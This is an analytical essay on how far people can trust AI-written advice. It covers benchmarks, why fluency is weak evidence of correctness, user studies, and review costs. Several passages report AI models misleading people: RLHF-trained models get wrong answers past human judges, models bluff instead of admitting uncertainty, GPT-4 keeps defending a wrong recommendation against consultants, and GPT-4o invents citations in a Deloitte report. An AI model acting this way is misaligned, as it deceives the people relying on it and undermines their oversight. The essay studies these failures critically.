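A firm that doesn't know the right answer can still run the same task several times, group the outputs by what they recommend, and treat disagreement as a warning. In BCG's brand case, it would count how many memos choose each brand and ignore differences in wording.

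Suppose a model has an 80% chance of choosing the right brand on each independent run. In five runs, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If the misleading spreadsheet instead gives the model an 80% chance of choosing one particular wrong brand, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time. The firm would see the five memos agree equally often in both cases.

Agreement can therefore expose errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that the model makes every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. Their method samples several answers, uses a language model to help group them by meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. They offer it for detecting arbitrary errors and don't claim it catches errors a model has learned to make consistently.

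Given the 76% figure, repeatable failures seem common, but checking for agreement might still catch some of them, because an agent can fail five times with five different wrong answers. GAIA's questions allow many wrong answers, so agreement might work fairly well there. The brand case has only two wrong answers, and the spreadsheet favours one conclusion. A choice between a few options, one of which looks attractive for a bad reason, is close to the worst case for this method, and advisers are often asked to make such choices.

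A firm can make the test harder by changing the wording of the request between runs. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but all the original information. Most models handled the rewrites well on τ-bench, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. The researchers think that a slightly different reading of an open-ended question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search. If a recommendation changes when only the style of the request has changed, it is a poor candidate for sending out unchecked. A consistent recommendation could still be wrong, because the model may make the same mistake on every run.

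### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind combined repeated runs with changes to the question in a benchmark released on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that people can answer without specialist knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task.

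Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and each could solve every family when allowed four tries. When the researchers required success on every try and every version, the top five passed an average of 85.8% of families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Among the 12 models in the paper's main comparison, the lowest score on this strict test was 18.6%, although all 12 could solve at least 98.5% of families when allowed several tries.

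A user who tries a model once on an easy task and gets a good answer has therefore learned less than it seems. But the best models' errors cluster in particular families rather than falling at random. The strict test appears to require 16 right answers per family, from four tries at each of four versions. If it required only four, a model that is right 96% of the time could not score below 84%, yet one of the top five scored 80.5%. A model that was right 97% of the time and made errors at random would get all 16 right in only about 61% of families, whereas the actual average was 85.8%.

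Many of these clusters involve pictures. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with it than with text and symbols. A chart or scanned page in a client's files might therefore be a better warning than the model's confidence, and a firm can see it before running the model. The benchmark doesn't test this on professional documents, where the model may also have the figures behind a chart.

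The strict scores are easy to misread because they count a family as failed if the model makes at least one mistake over all the tries. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names the leading model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and concludes that it fails about one in thirteen easy questions, when this figure is its share of failed families. On a single try, the top five models get between one answer in 25 and one in 50 wrong.

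Even these rates don't apply to easy work in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for failures that people would not expect. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to a person. The BCG researchers similarly revised their case until GPT-4 failed it. Kelly and colleagues' benchmark shows that the best models of late 2026 still have such failures, and that people can't rule them out just because a task seems easy.

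## Why fluent text carries little evidence of correctness

A client who receives a memo written by a model can see how well it reads, but usually can't see the model's confidence or compare the memo with repeated runs of the same request. Good writing is evidence that advice is right only if right advice tends to be better written than wrong advice. That is often true of people's work but much less true of a model's, because training makes a model write well whether or not it has the right answer. Style is still weak evidence, since models hedge somewhat more often when they are wrong.

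### How much a fluent memo should count

The odds that a memo is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Learning that the memo is fluent multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio,

LR = P(fluent, if right) / P(fluent, if wrong).

If the ratio is 1, fluency is no evidence at all.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 70% of the tasks a firm gives a model are within the model's abilities and, for simplicity, that the model always succeeds on those and always fails on the rest. Its output is fluent on 98% of the tasks it can do and 95% of the tasks it can't do. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so fluent output raises the probability of success from 70% to only 70.6%.

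Now suppose a human author is also right 70% of the time, but writes fluently 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. Her likelihood ratio is 2.67, so a fluent memo raises the chance that she is right from 70% to 86%.

| | Human author | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent when right | 80% | 98% |
| Fluent when wrong | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of being right if fluent | 86% | 70.6% |
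| Chance of being right if not fluent | 40% | 48% |
| Share of memos that are not fluent | 35% | 3% |
| AUROC of fluency | 0.75 | 0.515 |

A badly written memo is a warning in both cases. But the model rarely writes one, so a firm that rejected every badly written memo would catch only 5% of the model's failures.

The strength of fluency as evidence of correctness depends almost entirely on how often incorrect memos are fluent. If 95% of them are, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05, even if every correct memo is fluent. Fluency can also increase while correctness falls. In the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 raised the coherence ratings of the brand memos but lowered the share that were correct.

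Clients often don't know whether a person or a model wrote a memo. If each wrote half the memos in the example, a fluent memo would have a 77% chance of being right. If the model wrote 90% of them, the chance would fall to 72%. Clients would then give a human author much less credit for writing well, even though her own work had not changed.

### Why good writing is informative in people's work

Good writing is some evidence that a person is right, because people find it hard to explain clearly what they don't understand. An adviser who has misunderstood a client's tax position will often write something vague or contradict herself. Good writing also takes time, and someone who has taken care over the wording has probably taken care over the analysis. The evidence is imperfect even for people, since some write well about things they have got wrong. It is weaker for a model, which can produce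 polished text on any subject in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the link between the quality of a text and the effort behind it on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short coding jobs with a written proposal and a price. They had an LLM score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it engaged with the particular job, and used click data to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

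Before ChatGPT, a given worker wrote more tailored proposals when she spent longer on them. Among workers who got the job, each extra point for tailoring was associated with about a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have known this, because a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as cutting her price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250.

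The website then introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT. In the later period, the score no longer predicted five-star work. The later sample is smaller, but large enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the old one. The time a worker spent on the application predicted good work almost as well as before, so diligent workers were still better, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

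Galdin and Silbert also separated tailoring from generic qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. Before ChatGPT, employers paid extra for tailoring, but the generic qualities had no clear effect on whom they hired. Grammar and tone by themselves may never have been strong evidence of ability, so the 80% and 30% in the example could overstate their value as evidence.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same tool using 5.8 million applications. They measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job post and whether the employer contacted the worker. After the tool launched, the correlation between the two fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't see who had used it. The same thing happened to the human author in the example.

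Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores instead. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* lists reviews and trusted brands among the ways buyers cope when they can't judge quality directly. Clients of an advisory firm may likewise rely on its reputation, but that reputation comes from past work, much of which the firm's staff may have done without AI.

These two studies share a website and a tool, so they are not independent evidence. A proposal also only promises work, whereas a memo is the work itself, and scientific papers are closer to memos. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and counted a paper as successful if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published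 it by June 2024.

Papers with more complex writing were more likely to succeed if they showed no sign of LLM use, but less likely to if they did. The same reversal appeared in expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

The reversal doesn't prove that LLMs hide weak research. Long words and publication are imperfect measures of fluency and correctness. Kusumegi and colleagues detect LLM use from the wording of abstracts, so they probably miss authors who edited the model's text heavily. The papers they detected, especially the most ornate ones, may come from authors who took less care in general. But either way, a reader who judged the papers by their writing would be misled.

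### How training produces fluent mistakes

A model first learns to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this stage teaches spelling more reliably than facts. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from everyone else's.

Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise by comparing writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two. A language model can do this by calling a statement valid whenever it assigns the statement a probability above a certain cutoff. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate when it classifies. The model will therefore produce errors wherever it can't tell valid statements from invalid ones, and nothing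 in this process makes those errors less well written.

The proof gives a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum applies to a model that has only learned to predict text and whose probabilities roughly match the training text. Later training could in principle remove the errors, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never make one.

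The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, though they were in the requested format.

The general argument covers errors from badly learned patterns as well as errors about isolated facts such as birthdays. This matters for advice, which seldom depends on such facts. In the brand case, for example, GPT-4 had the decisive facts in its files. If a model can't tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one, we should expect it to write both equally well.

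Developers then train and test the model on questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring teaches models to bluff, as students do in exams, instead of warning readers that an answer is uncertain. They argue that the main benchmarks should stop penalising uncertainty.

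Human ratings can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, developers train a second model to imitate those judgements, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. An error that raters don't notice doesn't lower an answer's rating. In an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and statements that were true but misleading.

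### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared each of two small open models before and after RLHF. One model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

Forty-five people judged whether the outputs were correct. They had three minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the whole passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) carefully. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward based on general chatbot preferences and the other with a reward based on judgements of similar arguments.

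| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved many more of their mistakes. Before RLHF, the model that argued for answers often made its mistakes easy to spot, for example by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more plausible evidence. The programs that models wrote became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the few tests that people thought to write.

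Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the original study's code. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

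Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward training using the full stories, a newer model and an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but that pattern didn't return. Cutting the stories therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but may not fully explain why it learned to be convincing.

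They did not repeat the part of the study with human judges, and they retrained only one of the three setups. The programming experiment had the same fault in a milder form, with about a third of its problems cut off. The table is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF makes errors more convincing. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the incentive exists, and they note that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

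The faulty experiment is still relevant to advice because it trained a model to argue for answers when neither the model nor the reward model had enough information to determine which answer was right. Raters who score a business memo without seeing the client's files are in much the same position as that reward model. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This fits the view that the damage comes from rewarding answers that look right when nobody can check them.

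### What style can still reveal

Style can give some indication of whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged without being asked to in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, which implies that about 44% of all answers were wrong.

A hedge is therefore a useful warning, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that an answer is right. The likelihood ratio for an unhedged answer is 88.9/75.3, or about 1.18, so seeing no hedge raises the chance that the answer is right from 56% to only 60%. A firm that checked every hedged answer would check 17% of the answers and catch 25% of the errors. Checking the same number at random would catch 17% of the errors. The AUROC of the hedging signal is 0.56.

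Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* left out what they referred to, so a model that answered had to guess what the user meant. These answers were wrong 52% of the time. The model stated its assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 cases. Clients' requests are often incomplete too, and an adviser who receives a confident memo may see no sign that the model filled in a missing fact.

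Readers may also expect more hedging than models provide. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and LLMs advised quiz-takers on which answers to choose, and the people used hedging words about 40% more often than the LLMs. Someone used to human advisers could easily mistake a model's normal tone for unusual certainty. In *Machine Bullshit*, RLHF increased models' use of weasel words, so some of the hedges that models do use may have little to do with uncertainty.

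Hedges may be more useful when a model has to choose one deliberately. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tests a method in which a model's answer separates its own knowledge from the content of its sources, and marks that knowledge with one of three levels of hedge. For both models tested, accuracy fell as the wording became less certain. A firm can therefore use the hedges to decide which claims to check first, but not to assign each claim a probability.

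A model's reasoning can provide more evidence of correctness than its final answer does. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that reasoning models write longer responses when they are wrong, with more hedges and more words such as "alternatively" and "however". *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which studies models that label classroom conversations, also finds more tentative wording and more phrases like "I think" in the reasoning behind wrong labels. It calls confident wording a reliable sign of accuracy, but its evidence is a difference between averages (p < 0.001), which can be statistically clear and still be of little use for identifying errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the difference in hedging had a p-value of 0.0002, but the AUROC was only 0.56 (0.5 is chance).

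Long, hesitant reasoning may also mean only that the question was hard, and a firm could have estimated that difficulty before running the model. And the client normally receives the finished memo without the reasoning.

A model's text can leave out uncertainty that is present in the model. DeepSeek gave three birthdays, each a definite date, and only the disagreement between them showed that it was guessing. Examining a model's activations doesn't always recover what the text omits. Wen and colleagues trained a probe on activations to detect wrong programs. This kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model after RLHF.

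A contradiction is much stronger evidence of error than a hedge. If a memo recommends one brand in its summary and another in its conclusion, the reader can tell without outside evidence that at least one recommendation is wrong. A missing section or a table that doesn't add up is a similar warning. But raters notice these flaws too, and training that penalises them will tend to remove them from wrong answers as well as right ones. A firm that relies on such signs would therefore have to measure again, with each new model, how many errors they still reveal.

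## How well people judge, before and after they see the output

Firms usually let workers decide when to use a model and whether to trust its answer. People's forecasts of what a model can do are somewhat informative, but too optimistic. Reading a model's explanation makes people more confident but does little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They do better when they can easily check an answer against something other than the model, and such checks are harder for advice than for code.

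### Generalising from one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on every task, so people try it on a few and guess about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people online how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, showed them how an LLM had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks.

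For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it could answer the other. When people did revise their estimate, it was more often because of a wrong answer than a right one. If a model got a basic question about colour wrong, people were likely to change their minds about whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but a right answer made little difference. This is a sensible way to judge a person, because someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one too, but it works less well for a model with uneven abilities. In one example, people became more confident that Llama-2-70B could do a short piece of arithmetic after seeing it correctly answer a question about consumer spending, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

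People choose tasks based on what they believe a model can do, so a more capable model can give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it is always right. If she decides that the second model is good at mathematics in general and gives it equal numbers of problems from all three subjects, it is wrong a third of the time.

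The researchers then scored eight real models on how well people's beliefs about each model matched its answers. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and it gives more weight to that doubt when the user's threshold is higher. GPT-4 had the best score at a threshold of 50% (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

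That conclusion rests on very small differences. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and each comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so GPT-4's last place may well be noise. The level of the scores is more informative than their order. At such a high threshold, a score is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions the model got wrong, so these scores imply that people gave every model, on average, roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it went on to fail. A trained predictor estimated these beliefs, which adds some error, and all eight models are now old.

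### Errors on tasks that people find easy

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, some of whom later developed ADeLe, tested whether models fail where people expect them to. They ran 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and everyday jobs such as reformatting a list. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail it.

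People's expectations were useful, because the models made more errors on questions that people thought were harder. But the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. None of Meta's LLaMA models got 60% right, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

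People may therefore trust a model with easy questions because it has improved on hard ones. The earliest models failed at almost all additions, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, so people had good reason to expect a right answer to "Add 3913 and 92", but the researchers give this as an example of a request that could still fail.

These error rates are out of date, since the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* rarely fail an easy question on a single try. Users still can't assume that a model will do an easy task correctly.

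### Forecast, felt and measured time

In a randomised trial by METR, software developers misjudged how much AI helped them, although they have more experience with AI tools than most professionals and can see quickly whether their code runs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and spent about two hours on each task.

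Before starting each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for that task. When they allowed it, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also paid specialists in economics and machine learning for accurate forecasts of the result. The last column applies each percentage to a task that takes an hour without AI.

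| | Change in time when AI was allowed | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how much AI would help, and using it for months barely changed their minds. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have taken this to mean that they were working faster.

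The slowdown happened partly because the developers failed to predict which tasks would take longer with AI. Using it was optional even when the researchers allowed it, so if the developers had known, they could have done those tasks without it and lost almost no time. But in the screen recordings that the researchers analysed, the developers used AI on 83.6% of the tasks where they could.

Because the trial had only 16 developers, the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new or unfamiliar projects, where AI may help more. The trial also measured time rather than correctness, so it tests whether people know when AI helps them, not whether they know what the model can do alone.

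The slowdown may have disappeared since then. METR (2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

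*Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of AI-assisted programming, reports that the original group's result was "essentially unchanged". This seems to be a misreading, because the two numbers are almost the same size but the first is a slowdown and the second is a speedup.

METR calls its new data "very weak evidence" because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part.

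METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, because the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most. That is plausible if developers now know where AI helps, but the first trial gave good reason to doubt that they do, and practice with ChatGPT didn't help the consultants in BCG's data science experiment predict what it could do. If developers' expectations are still no better than in early 2025, leaving those tasks out would bias the estimate much less.

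### What readers learn from an explanation

A reader has more to go on once the model has answered, but the extra information may not help her much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. The study used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. For trivia, the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

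The model's confidence was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers or, for trivia, to its answer being true. Readers did not see these probabilities.

| | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The firm in the earlier example wants to catch 24 of 30 failures among 100 tasks. If it chose tasks at random, it would need to check 80. Under the same assumptions as before, using its readers' impressions to choose, with an AUROC of 0.59, would reduce this to about 73. Using the model's hidden confidence, with an AUROC of 0.75, would reduce it to about 56.

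Readers were also overconfident on the exam questions, but the study's design may exaggerate this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who expected an ordinary set of questions would have overestimated the models even if her general impression of them was accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

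Readers, most of whom lacked specialist knowledge, found answers more convincing when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations of about a hundred words and 0.57 when they saw no reasons.

Readers did respond to the statements of uncertainty. The researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence, so it was often misleading. When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. This is encouraging, but the researchers filtered existing data and chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence to suit it, so a firm would need to test the method on new questions.

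Better judgement of the answers didn't lead to better decisions. In the exam experiments, participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can find a better one or ask a specialist, but these participants could do neither.

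Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked people to mark models' outputs as correct, incorrect or not an answer, or to say they were unsure. People recognised that some questions were hard but didn't reject answers to them more often, even though more of those answers were wrong. They reliably caught errors only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. A person only has to compare two sets of letters to check an anagram, however hard it was to solve.

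### Challenging the model

A consultant who doubts a model's answer can question the model about it, but the evidence she gets comes from the same source as the answer. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh's article for MIT Sloan, reports on a study by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues of BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4 about answers they doubted.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants whose task matches the brand case. The same number had GPT-4 for the brand case, so these are almost certainly the same people. Only 72 of them tried to validate GPT-4's output. If both figures describe the same group, about 70% never challenged the model, although the case was designed to make it fail.

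When consultants did question its recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and arguments for it. If they persisted, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be careful, but still gave the same recommendation. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 supplied large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had asked for. Given the results on longer explanations, this could easily make a consultant more confident in the recommendation without giving her better grounds for trusting it.

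Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". Their conversation records show how GPT-4 responded, but not that its persuasion caused anyone to choose the wrong brand. Consultants who challenged the model may already have differed from the others. A stronger test would randomly assign people either a model that defends its answers or one that responds neutrally to challenges, then compare how many in each group get the case right.

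The education technology writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used a model from 2023, and that GPT-4 did what people do when asked to justify an answer. Both points are fair. But a newer model might instead change its answer too readily. If it does so whenever a user objects, its agreement is as uninformative as GPT-4's resistance.

Walsh reports several recommendations from the researchers, including checking facts outside the chat, which addresses the problem directly, and using a separate AI system to criticise the output. A second system has no earlier answer to defend, but it could miss the same interview remark as the first. Training people to write better prompts is no substitute, since consultants who received a prompting overview did worse on the brand case than those with GPT-4 alone.

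### The errors in Deloitte's report

A case from Australia shows that professional review can miss a suspect citation. In 2025 the government published a report by Deloitte on the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of. Its supposed author was a law professor at his university, and the title was outside her field.

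The book didn't exist. Rudge also found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department that commissioned the report said its recommendations were unchanged.

Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught these errors before publication, even though they were among the easiest kinds to check. Anyone with a library catalogue and access to the judgment could have found each one in a few minutes. Rudge knew the field well enough for one false reference to look odd, which gave him a reason to check the rest. A general reviewer might lack that knowledge.

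An invented book is also an unusually easy error to prove. If the same report had given too little weight to important evidence, an outsider might never have noticed, or might have put it down to a difference of opinion. The case doesn't show that false references are the most common errors in AI-assisted advice, because they may just be easier to find. A single scandal also doesn't show how often such errors occur.

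### Why advice is harder to check than code

A programmer can test a program by running it. The tests may be incomplete, but their results don't depend on how good the code looks. Many questions in advisory work have no such test.

Suppose that a task takes an adviser h hours without AI and v hours to verify when the model does it. The model has a success probability of p, the adviser catches every failure, and she redoes each failed task herself. If prompting takes no time, her average time with the model is

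v + (1 − p)h,

which is less than h only if v/h is less than p. For a memo that takes ten hours to write and a model that succeeds 70% of the time, verification has to take less than seven hours. If it takes five, she saves two hours on average. If she has to reread every interview to be sure that the model missed nothing, she may save no time at all. When she also misses some failures, the calculation is too kind to the model.

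Even in software, checking can become the bottleneck. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. Faros AI sells this kind of measurement, and the data don't prove that AI caused the increases, but they suggest that producing more work doesn't help much if nobody has time to check it.

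Catalini, Hui and Wu make this point more generally in a working paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. As a Straits Times column explains, they divide work by how easy it is to automate and to verify, and call work that is easy to automate but hard to verify the "runaway risk zone". This is useful for sorting tasks, but it doesn't measure how much of a firm's work is in that zone. The column also discusses Gans's model, in which users learn where AI is reliable by checking its output. Together, the paper and the model suggest that users will learn most slowly about AI's reliability on the tasks where they most need to know it.

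The outcome of following advice often comes late and is weak evidence of whether the advice was right. A client who invests in one brand may wait years for the results, and never sees what would have happened with the other brands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investing in the right brand gives a 60% chance of meeting the revenue target and investing in the wrong one gives 40%. A client who was 70% sure of the advice should then be 78% sure if the company meets the target and 61% sure if it doesn't.

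The alternative is to ask other experts, who may disagree. Downes doubts that the clothing case has a single correct answer. BCG thought it did, but 15.5% of the consultants who worked without AI chose a different brand from the official one. Any two consultants picked at random from everyone who worked without AI would have chosen different brands about a quarter of the time. Experts would presumably disagree more often about a real client's problem, which isn't designed to have one right answer.

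Imperfect reviewers also reject good work, and the better the model is, the larger the share of their rejections that are mistaken. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 memos right, and a reviewer judges each memo correctly 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She will reject nine of the ten wrong memos, but also nine of the 90 right ones, so half the memos she rejects are fine. If the model improved to 99 right memos out of 100, she would reject about 11 right memos for every wrong one, and her colleagues might reasonably stop listening to her.

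### When experts catch errors

Expert review can still be useful. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects well and could test what the AI had written. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. Some of the code they rejected may have been correct but badly organised, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often they detected errors.

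Being this careful did not make AI worthwhile for them. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and more time on prompting and waiting. Checking can protect the quality of the work but still leave people slower than if they had done it themselves.

The brand case of Dell'Acqua and colleagues also suggests that experts don't simply accept everything a model tells them. About 65% of the consultants with access to GPT-4 chose the right brand, against 84.5% of those without AI. If GPT-4 usually recommended the wrong brand, then roughly three in four of the consultants who could have solved the case alone still solved it when they had access to GPT-4, though some of them may never have asked it for a recommendation.

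People who caught errors usually had evidence besides the model's output. The developers had tests and years of experience with the code, Rudge knew the literature, and the participants who checked anagrams had the letters in front of them. General skill seems to help less when the model supplies a complete and plausible answer, as it could in the brand case. An adviser can create some independent evidence by writing down her own recommendation before she reads the model's, though this takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

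A firm can also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by giving the same document to two of them, who work separately. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found. If she also found half of all the errors, the document has 20, and both reviewers missed 4 of them.

This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see. Both reviewers might spot a missing figure but fail to notice that a remark in one interview contradicts the spreadsheet. The firm could test for this by deliberately putting an error of that kind into a document and counting how many of its reviewers catch it.

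## What current tests of professional work measure

A firm that doesn't want to test a model on its own work can look up the model's score on a published test of professional tasks. The best scores on the main tests in 2026 range from 16% to 85%, largely because the testers chose different kinds of work and counted different things as success. None of these scores measures the share of advisory work that lies within a model's abilities, although rising scores are some evidence that models are becoming more useful.

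### The three main tests

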